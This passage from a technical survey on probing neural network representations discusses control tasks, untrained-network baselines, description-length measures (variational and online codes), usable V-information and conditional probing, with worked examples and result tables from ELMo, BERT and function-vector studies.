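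*Refit the Probe* shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. Its tasks require a model to track something as it reads, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or how deeply brackets are nested. Control probes trained on the shuffled labels stayed within 0.003 of the accuracy that position alone allows, which was 0.500 for the odd-or-even task and 0.242 for brackets. Probes trained on the real labels scored at least 0.9997 on both. This rules out position and label frequency as explanations for the real probes' accuracy. The control doesn't measure a probe's capacity to memorise, because the shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new sequences.

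### Untrained networks

Another way to test what a probe can learn on its own is to keep the real labels and replace the trained network with an untrained one. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* with LSTMs, networks that process a sentence word by word and keep a running summary of it. They compared LSTMs trained on several tasks, including translation and predicting the next word, with an LSTM whose weights they set at random and never trained. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

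The probes predicted parts of speech and supertags, 1,327 labels that describe a word's grammatical role in much more detail. With probes trained on all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM came within 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. With 1% of the data, it fell below every trained network and below a method that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags from the same cut in data.

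Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe had recovered nearby words from the untrained LSTM's vectors and memorised which tags go with which combinations of words. To check, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Probes did better with the untrained LSTM than with any trained one. The untrained LSTM therefore preserved nearby words well, and a probe with enough labelled examples could learn to tag from them.

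The comparison with an untrained network accounts for more than memorising because it uses the real labels. A probe on its activations can learn that a word after "the" is rarely a verb, combine features, and use anything in the input that correlates with the labels. None of this helps on a control task that gives each word a random tag. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) still uses the untrained baseline, treating a language model with random weights as a practical floor for probe accuracy.

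The untrained network is a weaker baseline if its activations make words easier to identify than a trained network's do, because the probe can then memorise more, which raises the baseline. Hewitt and Liang found this when they compared ELMo's two trained layers with a baseline that passed ELMo's trained vectors for single words through an untrained LSTM. In each table cell, the first number is accuracy on real tags and the second is selectivity.

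| Activations | Linear probe | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 / 20.6 | 97.1 / 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.3 / 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 / 31.4 | 97.0 / 8.8 |

A multilayer probe predicts parts of speech no more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained LSTM. But it learns random tags with 95.5% accuracy from the untrained LSTM and only 88.2% from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that words are harder to identify in the second layer, and that the probe must make up for this by using something ELMo learned about grammar. They suggest that the first layer's slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy, which many studies had taken as evidence that it represents parts of speech better, may also be due to words being easier to identify there. The inference is plausible, though the second layer still contains a good deal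 of information about word identity.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity as its main measurement, following 12 properties through 19 training stages of two Pythia models. However, selectivity can rise either because the property has become easier to read or because the words have become harder to identify.

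### Should a probe be penalised for memorising?

Pimentel and colleagues object to the whole approach because they see no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the property. Even a probe that memorises which tag goes with which word uses information that R carries about T.

They also criticise the control task for giving each word a single label, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging require context. In English, for example, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best solution to the control task is then a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns a word's label if the word occurred in the training data and the most common label otherwise. If 4% of test words are new and the most common label is right for 15% of those, the table scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.85 = 96.6%.

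Pimentel and colleagues then question why probes should be penalised for memorising. People memorise a large part of their language, including the words themselves, and selecting probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They also interpret the mistakes with names like "Systems" in the opposite way to Hewitt and Liang. The multilayer probe made fewer mistakes overall, so they think a researcher who uses the linear probe is more likely to misjudge what the network has learned.

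The argument about information is sound, but Hewitt and Liang want to know how much of the task the network has done, which I(T;R) does not measure. For the comparison with the untrained LSTM, for example, Pimentel and colleagues recommend a more complex probe to reduce the risk of misreading the second layer. But if both networks are injective, perfect probes on the full set of activations would perform equally well on both.

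A lookup table can solve the control task, but this is a weaker objection than it seems, because Hewitt and Liang designed the task to be solvable only by memorising. A probe also has a harder problem than the table, since it receives a vector and has to work out the word. The objection about ambiguity is stronger, because a probe needs context to predict the real tags of words like "love" but never needs it for control tags. Subtracting control accuracy from real accuracy therefore doesn't remove the memorised part of the real score.

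The remark about human memory does not distinguish the network's memory from the probe's. ELMo may well have memorised which words are usually nouns, and a researcher would want to credit it for that. But a probe can learn the same list from its training labels, and the control task measures how well the probe can do this.

### Whether the two criteria are equivalent

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to settle the dispute with the formula that Pimentel and colleagues had used:

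H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

Here KL is the probe's average penalty for misjudging the true probabilities. H(T) is fixed, so Zhu and Rudzicz say a low cross-entropy could come from either high mutual information or a low KL term caused by the probe learning the task. They conclude that Hewitt and Liang's distinction is valid after all.

But these are not alternatives, because learning by the probe can never make up for missing information. H(T) − I(T;R) equals H(T | R), and neither this nor KL can be negative, so the cross-entropy can be close to zero only if both are. Hewitt and Liang ask why KL is low. The network may have stored the property in a form that is easy to extract, or the probe may be powerful enough to extract it from a difficult one, and the formula doesn't distinguish these cases.

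Zhu and Rudzicz's second result concerns the choice of a probe. They measure selectivity in bits by subtracting the probe's cross-entropy on the real labels from its cross-entropy on the control labels, C. Applying the formula to both gives, for a fixed R,

H_q(C | R) − H_q(T | R) = I(T;R) + KL_C − KL_T + constant

The constant contains I(C;R) and the entropies of the two sets of labels, none of which depends on the probe. Pimentel and colleagues' estimate of the gain has the same structure, except that the other penalty comes from a probe that takes the control function's output as input and predicts the real labels. The error in each criterion is therefore the difference between two KL terms. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that these errors are equal apart from irrelevant terms, so researchers using either criterion would choose the same probes.

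They reach that conclusion by assuming that the control labels are independent of R, which makes KL_C depend only on the label frequencies. Hewitt and Liang's labels are far from independent of R, since a probe can predict 92.8% of them from it. With those labels, KL_C is smaller for probes that memorise better. Selectivity is meant to detect this memorisation, so the term is relevant. The derivation still shows that the two criteria have errors of the same form, and that neither error can be calculated without the true probabilities.

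Their experiments give weak support for the equivalence. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked the probes twice, once by selectivity in accuracy and once by estimated gain in bits. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish.

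Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because it matches two comparisons in which only the unit changes. Selectivity in accuracy and selectivity in bits correlated at 0.06 to 0.13, and gain in accuracy and gain in bits at 0.13 to 0.18. All these correlations are low, which suggests that accuracy and cross-entropy rank probes very differently, whichever control is used. Zhu and Rudzicz don't report the correlation between selectivity and gain when both are in bits, which is the pair the derivation is about.

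By both criteria, slight weight decay helped, and stopping training before about four passes through the data hurt. Without weight decay, a probe with a single hidden layer of 40 units did better by both criteria than one with no hidden layer, so the smallest probes were not always the best.

### Object colours and function vectors

A control can reverse a study's conclusion, as it did in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), which studies function vectors. To make a function vector, a researcher averages a language model's activations on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as naming the colour of an object, and subtracts the average on prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the activations often makes the model perform the task. Nadaf asked whether the right answer can be read from the model's intermediate layers when this works.

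Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, for 72 combinations. He began with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final readout to an earlier layer and needs no training. The tuned lens also corrects the scale and offset of each activation. The most flexible decoder was a multilayer probe with 1,024 hidden units that scored every token in the vocabulary. Nadaf counted an answer as correct if it was among a decoder's ten highest-scoring tokens, and he set the threshold for success at a top-10 accuracy of 0.10.

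He trained the probe on 80% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, so no test object had appeared in training. For each probe, he also trained a control on the same activations, with the answers shuffled at random among the inputs. The real probe had to beat its control by at least 0.05. The table shows top-10 accuracy for object colours.

| Model | Logit lens | Multilayer probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
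| Llama, base | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.388 | 0.882 | 0.956 |
| Gemma, base | 0.729 | 0.882 | 0.963 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 |
| Mistral, base | 0.600 | 0.868 | 0.941 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 |

The control scored higher than the real probe every time, even though its answers had nothing to do with the objects. Without the control, the real probe's results would have seemed to show that all six models store the colour and that in three of them only a non-linear probe can read it. The task has only about eight colours and allows ten guesses, so a probe that ignores the object and lists the common colours will usually include the right one. Memorising doesn't explain the control's score, because the test objects are new.

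The control also affects the overall comparison of decoders. The table counts each of the 72 combinations under the simplest decoder that could read the answer. The last column ignores the control and is derived from Nadaf's figures for the individual combinations.

| Simplest successful decoder | With the control | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 | 1 |
| Multilayer probe | 5 | 9 |
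| None | 5 | 1 |

Three of the four combinations that change involve object colours. The fourth is naming a word's first letter in the base version of Llama, where the probe scored 0.331 and its control 0.309. In other cases the probe passed easily. On first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, for example, the probe scored 0.912, its control 0.346 and the logit lens 0.081.

The margins are sometimes very thin. Nadaf had 85 objects, so the test set contained 17, each in eight differently worded prompts. A single object accounts for 0.059 of the accuracy, which is more than the 0.05 margin a probe needs to pass, and the base Llama's probe trailed its control by exactly 0.059. These figures give no evidence that the probe read the colour, but they can't show that the colour is missing. The logit lens scored well above the threshold in three of the models, but Nadaf ran no control for it,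 and a model that ranked every colour highly after any question about colour would also score well.

The five combinations that no decoder could read are also only weak evidence that the answers are absent, because the multilayer probe failed on some tasks that the logit lens handled easily. For capital cities in the base version of Gemma, the lens scored 0.933 and the probe 0.000. The probe probably failed because nearly every country has a different capital, so the cities it was tested on had never been the right answer in its training data. The lens instead uses a readout that Gemma learned from far more text.

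## Measuring the effort of extraction by description length

Hewitt and Liang saw a large difference in accuracy between real and random tags only after restricting their multilayer probes, and Zhang and Bowman had to discard 99% of their labels before an untrained network looked clearly worse than trained ones. Voita and Titov regard both steps as indirect ways of accounting for the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy, and they measure that effort in bits.

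The description length is the total number of bits that a sender, Alice, needs to send the labels for n words to a receiver, Bob. Both have the activations for the words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to use as few bits as possible. If Bob already had her trained probe, the message's length in bits would be the probe's cross-entropy, summed over all n labels. He doesn't, so the message must also convey the probe, directly or indirectly. Without a probe, Alice could use the same number of bits for every label, for a total of n log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. This uniform code takes about 5.2 million bits for the 950,028 Penn Treebank tags.

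### The variational code

Alice could send the probe's weights first. The default probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has 2,071,045 parameters. At 32 bits each, they take 66 million bits, almost 13 times as many as sending the labels without a probe.

Most of this precision is wasted, because small changes to most weights hardly affect the predictions. In the variational code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over the probe's m weights θ. Alice then trains another distribution over the weights, β, which is wide for weights whose exact value doesn't matter. She draws θ from β and sends it at a fine precision ε, which takes −log₂[α(θ)εᵐ] bits.

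She can recover part of this cost. Drawing the weights takes −log₂[β(θ)εᵐ] random bits, and Alice can use bits from some other message instead. Once Bob has all the labels, he can repeat her training, work out β and read the other message from the weights she chose. Subtracting these bits cancels the precision, and the average net cost of the weights is

E[log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ)] = KL(β‖α)

where E is the average over weights drawn from β. Adding the cost of the labels gives the variational code:

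L_var = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ q(tᵢ | rᵢ, θ)]

Training minimises this sum, so a weight becomes precise only if the precision saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the encoding of the weight. For example, suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight with mean 1 takes 1.2 bits to encode if its standard deviation under β is 0.5, and 3.3 bits if it is 0.1. A weight that training leaves at the prior takes no bits.

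Memorising labels adds to the description length. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random labels. Ordinary training can fit such labels, but variational training ended with a code length equal to that of the uniform code and no information in the weights.

### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its initial weights, the training procedure and a division of the data into blocks. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both then train a probe on it, and because they follow the same procedure they end up with identical probes, which Alice uses to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. If the first block has n₁ labels and q_j is the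 probe trained on the first j blocks, the total is

L_online = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ q_j(tᵢ | rᵢ)

where the sum runs over all later labels, each encoded with the latest probe. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. Alice sends lion labels for 800 photographs, half of which contain a lion, using activations from either an "easy" or a "hard" layer.

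| Photographs in block | Labels already sent | Easy: bits per label | Easy: bits for block | Hard: bits per label | Hard: bits for block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.22 | 44 | 0.70 | 140 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.30 | 120 |
| **800** | | | **254** | | **455** |

Suppose that, for either layer, a probe trained on all 800 labels has a cross-entropy of 0.20 bits, both on these photographs and on new ones. An ordinary probing experiment would find no difference between the layers, but the hard layer's code is 201 bits longer because its probe needs more examples to learn the property.

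Voita and Titov estimate the model's description length by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final probe, here 160, from the online code length. This leaves 94 bits for the easy layer and 295 for the hard one. The subtraction was only a heuristic, because an online code encodes only labels, not weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a proof that the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, provided the final model fits its training labels almost perfectly. They tested image classifiers, and their condition would fail for a probe whose activations leave real uncertainty about the labels.

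### The link to mutual information

The variational lower bound on mutual information carries over to codes. If the examples are independent, no code for the labels can average fewer than nH(T | R) bits, so

nH(T) − E[L] ≤ nI(T;R)

In the lion example, the easy layer saves 546 of 800 bits, or 0.68 bits per label, and the hard layer saves 0.43 bits per label. If these figures are typical, both are lower bounds on I(T;R). But the final probe's cross-entropy gives a tighter bound of 0.80 bits for both layers, so description length is the worse estimate of mutual information.

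Description length has the advantage of including the effort of learning. The expected length of an online code is nH(T | R) plus the KL penalties of all the probes used to produce it. In an injective network, any difference in expected description length between complete layers comes from these penalties.

### Real and random tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's real and control tags, using the default probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's input layer. Each table cell lists the result for the real tags first, then the result for the control tags. The accuracies come from an ordinary probe on test data, and the description lengths are for the training labels and are in kilobits.

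| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, accuracy differs by less than six points between real and control tags, while the control tags need more than five times as many bits with either code. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control tags, but their code is still longer, by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7. (The paper says the control codes are at least twice as long, which is true only of layers 1 and 2.)

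The control code must be long at every layer because the control tags are random, so any code must on average use the full entropy of the tag distribution for each distinct word. Later occurrences of that word could need almost no more bits, if the probe can identify the word. The control code gets longer from layer 0 to layer 2, which fits Hewitt and Liang's finding that words are harder to identify in the second layer.

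The variational method that Voita and Titov used also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 664 of 1,024 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, or about 40,000 weights. The probe for control tags kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, or about 307,000 weights. Hewitt and Liang had found by trial that a narrow probe is enough for the real tags, whereas the variational method narrows the probe during training.

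### How stable the results are

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The table shows the range of results on layer 1.

| Measure | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 97.5–97.8 | 82.0–92.7 |
| Variational code (kilobits) | 82–85 | 468–648 |
| Online code (kilobits) | 87–96 | 477–790 |

The real tags had the shorter code in every setting and on every layer, but on layer 0 accuracy was higher for the control tags in eight of the ten settings. Description length therefore ranks the labels consistently by difficulty, though the size of the difference depends on the probe. With the online code, the control tags on layer 1 took 5.4 to 8.8 times as many bits as the real ones. None of the ten probes was linear, so the experiment doesn't show whether a linear probe would give similar lengths.

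The random seed also affected description length less than it affected accuracy. The ordinary probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2 with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another, which reversed the layers' ranking. The description lengths of the two layers stayed well apart across five seeds.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy with random weights above the input layer. They used a larger collection of text and seven tasks, including part-of-speech tagging and constituent labeling (naming the type of a phrase). All figures are in kilobits.

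| Task | Code | Input layer | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Variational | 483 | 273 | 209 |
| Parts of speech | Online | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | Variational | 1,181 | 877 | 603 |
| Constituents | Online | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |

The trained layer has the shorter code in every comparison. But for parts of speech, the untrained layer achieves 77% of the trained layer's saving over the input layer with the variational code, and 62% with the online code. Even mixing in neighbouring words with random weights makes the tags much easier to learn.

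Voita and Titov's two codes give the same order in most rankings but different amounts, although they say that the codes agree. For constituents, the untrained layer achieves 53% of the saving under the variational code but only 12% under the online code. The order also differs in one case, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code is slightly shorter for the untrained second layer than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code is shorter for the trained layer (55 against 65).

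A short code does not show that the network computed the property. A small multilayer probe can learn the exclusive-or of two stored bits from a modest number of examples, so the code would be short even though the probe computes the exclusive-or itself.

### Dependence on the prior, the probe and the blocks

The length of a variational code depends on the prior. For the example weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 increases the bits needed to encode it from 3.3 to 5.9. *Pareto Probing* (2020) calls this dependence a fundamental problem that no refinement of the method removes. The code length also depends on the family of distributions allowed for β. Blier and Ollivier's variational code for the 60,000 digit labels took 22.2 kilobits and their online code only 4.1, while Voita and Titov's two codes were close in length. Voita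 and Titov suspect that the earlier variational method caused the larger gap.

The online code needs no explicit prior, but the choice of learning procedure plays a similar role. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give an exact case for tosses of a biased coin. If Alice always predicts heads with probability (heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1), her code has the same length as that of a Bayesian who starts from Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice. Nobody can write down the matching prior for a multilayer probe, but a different width, initialisation or learning rate would still change the code.

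The division into blocks can change the result greatly. If Alice sends the 800 lion labels in two blocks of 400, the easy layer takes 400 + 80 = 480 bits and the hard layer 400 + 120 = 520. The difference falls from 201 bits to 40 because the uniform code now covers most of the labels on which the easy layer's probe had an advantage. The order of the examples also matters, so researchers should shuffle them and use the same order for every layer they compare.

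### Dependence on the amount of data

A description length depends on the number of labels being encoded. Pimentel and Cotterell point out that it grows without limit as the dataset grows, at least if the activations leave some uncertainty about the labels. The ranking of two layers by description length can also change with the size of the dataset, which is the main objection in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020).

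In their example, an input is a string of random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are on. One representation is the string itself, and the other is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the string has 100 bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time (both numbers are invented). Given the copy, each label takes 0.469 bits to encode, however many labels there are. Given the string, each example is an equation about the secret subset. An ideal learner needs 1 bit for each label that it can't deduce from earlier equations and no bits for the rest. After 100 independent equations it can identify the subset, so the total never exceeds 100 bits. The code is shorter with the noisy copy up to about 213 labels, and with the string after that.

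The same thing happened with part-of-speech probes on ELMo. The input layer's code was 12% shorter than layer 1's with 461 examples, but 76% longer with 474,838.

Whitney and colleagues propose that the researcher first set a tolerance ε, the loss at which a probe counts as having solved the task. The **ε sample complexity** is the smallest number of examples with which the probe's expected loss reaches ε. The **surplus description length** adds up only the loss above ε:

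SDL = Σ max(L(i) − ε, 0)

where L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples. In the lion example with a tolerance of 0.25 bits, the easy layer's surplus is 75 + 5 = 80 bits and the hard layer's is 75 + 70 + 90 + 20 = 255. The easy layer needs 200 examples to reach the tolerance and the hard one 800, among the sizes tried. More data would not change these figures as long as the probes don't get worse.

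With too little data, the method gives only a lower bound. At ε = 0.1, no ELMo layer reached the tolerance with 461 examples. With the larger dataset, layer 1 reached it after 237,967 examples and layer 2 after 474,838, but the input layer never did.

The tolerance is a new choice that can decide the ranking, since a tolerance above 0.469 bits would favour the noisy copy in the example above. It also has to be higher than the lowest loss the probes can approach. Whitney and colleagues describe the surplus over the exact entropy as bounded, but Pimentel and Cotterell show that it grows without limit when the probe has continuous weights. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures still depend on the probe and how it learns.

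Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid setting a tolerance by subtracting n times the final model's test loss from the length of the online code. The result can be calculated from any dataset, and is 94 and 295 bits for the two lion layers. They developed this measure to study whether fine-tuning a language model brings out an ability it already had or teaches it a new one. Training a probe on frozen activations raises a similar question, though they did not test probes.

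### Recent uses

Researchers often compare description lengths across datasets by using their ratio to the length of the uniform code. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform code length by the online code length to compare how models encode the sounds of different languages, so a higher score means more compression. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the inverse ratio, so a lower score means more compression.

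Neither ratio removes the effect of dataset size. The uniform code for the easy lion layer is 2.3 times as long as its online code after 400 photographs and 3.1 times as long after 800, because the extra bits needed while the probe learns are spread over more labels. Unbalanced labels also inflate the score. If one photograph in ten contains a lion, a code that uses only this frequency and ignores the activations compresses the labels by a factor of 2.1. Comparing against H(T) instead of log₂ K would correct for this.

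Researchers have also applied the online code beyond language-model activations. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines it with control tasks to probe a time-series model. To save memory, it updates one probe continuously on new examples mixed with some old ones, so its code lengths are not directly comparable with those from a probe retrained for each block. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) use the online code to score explanations that highlight important words. Their probe uses the five highest importance scores to predict whether a model took its answer from the supplied text or from memory. They also report an estimate of mutual information, which they consider prone to overfitting. The two measures show similar trends.

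## Measuring the information that a limited probe can use

Description length measures how easily a probe can learn to extract a property. Another approach limits the functions a probe can use and doesn't measure how hard they are to learn. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) kept the formula for mutual information but replaced its unlimited decoder with the best decoder from a stated family.

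The researcher first chooses the family V, for example all linear probes on 1,024 activations. For any activations r, each member f of the family gives a probability distribution over the labels, f[r]. It also has a distribution f[∅] for the case where it receives no activations. Then

H_V(T | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[r](t)]

H_V(T) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](t)]

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where inf stands for the lowest value that members of V can reach or approach. The difference I_V is the usable information, or V-information.

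The family must also include probes that ignore the activations. If a member can output a distribution for one input, some member must output that distribution for every input. Ordinary linear and multilayer probes meet this condition because they can set their weights to zero and use only their constant terms. A linear probe without a constant term can't, so the measure can overstate the information. Suppose one photograph in ten contains a lion, an activation always equals 1, and the probe receives 0 when there is no activation. Without the activation, the probe can only output 50/50, for an average loss of 1 bit. With it, the activation's weight acts as the missing constant, and the loss can fall to 0.469 bits. The formula would give the difference, 0.531 bits, as the information in an activation that never changes.

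For class labels, a probe with constants can match the label frequencies, so H_V(T) equals H(T). The usable information is then

I_V(R → T) = I(T;R) − (smallest average KL divergence in V)

If we read probe accuracy as mutual information, this KL penalty is an estimation error. The definition of usable information, however, accounts for the smallest penalty that any probe in the family V can achieve. If V contains every function, that smallest penalty is zero and usable information equals mutual information.

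*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* describes mutual information as an upper bound on usable information. The bound holds for class labels but not in general. When the target T is a number and the probe family predicts it with a linear function plus Gaussian noise of variance ½, usable information in nats equals the variance explained. If T is +10 or −10 with equal probability and the representation R is a copy of T, usable information is 100 nats, while mutual information is 0.69 nats (1 bit).

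### Direction and processing

Unlike mutual information, usable information can depend on which variable is predicted from the other. Let R be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let T be 1 when R is nonzero and 0 otherwise. A linear probe predicting T from R can't do better than using the label frequencies, because T is 1 at both ends of R's range and 0 in the middle. In the other direction, a linear probe can give the exact probabilities of R for each value of T. The linear usable information is therefore 0 bits from R to T and 0.918 bits from T to R. Xu and colleagues cite a more extreme case from cryptography, which relies on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

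The data-processing inequality also fails for usable information. Decrypting a message, for example, increases the information about its topic that a language classifier can use. Xu and colleagues argue that representation learning has the same purpose, since its features are computed from the raw input and are useful because simple predictors can work with them. In these terms, the later blocks of Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 held more linearly usable information about the class than the earlier ones.

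### Exclusive-or again

The exclusive-or of two stored bits shows how much the family matters. Write s(a,b) for a linear probe's score and ℓ(z) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for its loss when the score favours the correct answer by z. The cross-entropy is the average over the four equally likely points:

¼ [ℓ(s(0,1)) + ℓ(s(1,0)) + ℓ(−s(0,0)) + ℓ(−s(1,1))]

The function ℓ is convex, so this average is at least the loss at the average margin:

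ℓ(¼ [s(0,1) + s(1,0) − s(0,0) − s(1,1)]) = ℓ(0) = 1 bit

The bracket is zero for any linear score, as in the earlier proof of the 75% limit. So H_V(T | R) is 1 bit, the same as H_V(T), and the linear usable information is zero.

Two ReLU units can compute h = |a − b|, and a probe with the score k(h − ½) has a cross-entropy of log₂(1 + e^(−k/2)). This is 0.01 bits at k = 10 and approaches zero as k grows. The usable information for a multilayer family is therefore the full bit, although no single probe in the family reaches it.

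A linear classifier can still be right 75% of the time on this problem. One such classifier answers "1" when a + b − 0.5 is positive and "0" otherwise. It answers "0" only at (0,0), where it is always right, and its "1" is right two times in three. Someone who sees only these answers is left with ¾ × 0.918 = 0.689 bits of uncertainty about T, so the answers carry 0.311 bits of information about it.

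The logistic probe can't use those 0.311 bits because its confidence has to grow steadily with the score. The score is highest at (1,1), the one point where the answer is wrong, and the cross-entropy of this probe is 1.13 bits, worse than guessing. Using the 0.311 bits takes a step that gives the same probability, two thirds, to all three points on the positive side. Adding that step to the family, or a single ReLU unit, changes the result:

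| Family | Lowest cross-entropy (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score with softmax | 1 | 0 |
| Linear score, threshold, then any two probabilities | 0.689 | 0.311 |
| One ReLU unit with softmax | 0.689 | 0.311 |
| Two or more ReLU units with softmax | 0 | 1 |

Many people would call the first two families linear, so a researcher who reports usable information has to state both how the probe computes scores and how it turns them into probabilities.

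### Estimating usable information

Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information reliably if the family isn't too flexible. The estimate takes N independent examples, finds the members of V with the lowest average loss on them, and uses those losses in place of the two entropies. If no log-probability in the family ever lies outside the range from −F to F, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate differs from the true value by no more than

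4ℜ_N + 2F √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

The first term accounts for overfitting. The Rademacher complexity ℜ_N measures how well the family's log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs assigned to N examples, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The second term accounts for chance variation in the sample.

These conditions are hard for probes to meet. With the same minimum probability of 1 in 1,000 as before, F is about 10 bits. The second term alone is then 0.12 bits at 95% confidence for the 203,762 English training words from the eleven-language experiment. The first term can be far larger. If the family can fit every possible labeling of the N examples, 4ℜ_N is about 2F, or 20 bits, for a property that has at most 4 bits of entropy.

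Xu and colleagues work out one example in full, the linear prediction of a numerical target, and even there the margin of error is large. With inputs and targets of length at most 1, suitably bounded weights and 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.35 nats at 95% confidence, while the usable information can't exceed 0.5 nats.

The theorem also assumes that the researcher has found the member of the family that best fits the sample. This is realistic for linear probes, whose training is a convex problem. For neural networks, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Data Checklist* that training may not find the best member. In practice, researchers use the trained probe's cross-entropy on held-out data. For class labels, if the label entropy is known, subtracting the cross-entropy from it gives, in expectation, a lower bound on the information that the family can use.

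### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from a layer's score, as Pimentel and colleagues did with BERT and fastText. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, object that this penalises the layer for lacking whatever the baseline has. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, gives the example of a four-word sentence in which "record" has an unusual part of speech. The baseline, a probe on the words alone, tags the other three words correctly. A second probe, on a vector that records the part of speech only when it isn't the word's usual one, tags only "record" correctly. Subtraction therefore gives the vector −50 points, even though it contains exactly what the baseline is missing.

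Their solution, conditional probing, trains one probe on the baseline B and another on B together with the layer's activations R. Measured in cross-entropy, the difference estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

In the example, the second probe tags all four words correctly and the vector gets credit for 25 points.

Hewitt and colleagues used this to test Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second partly because words are easier to identify from the first. The baseline was ELMo's input layer, and all the probes were linear. The table gives usable information in bits.

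| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (detailed English tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditioning on the word cuts the first layer's lead on parts of speech by at least half, which supports the suspicion. The remaining differences are about as small as the estimation errors. In theory, the conditional value can't be the lower of the two, because a probe can ignore the baseline, but it is lower for sentiment in layer 1.

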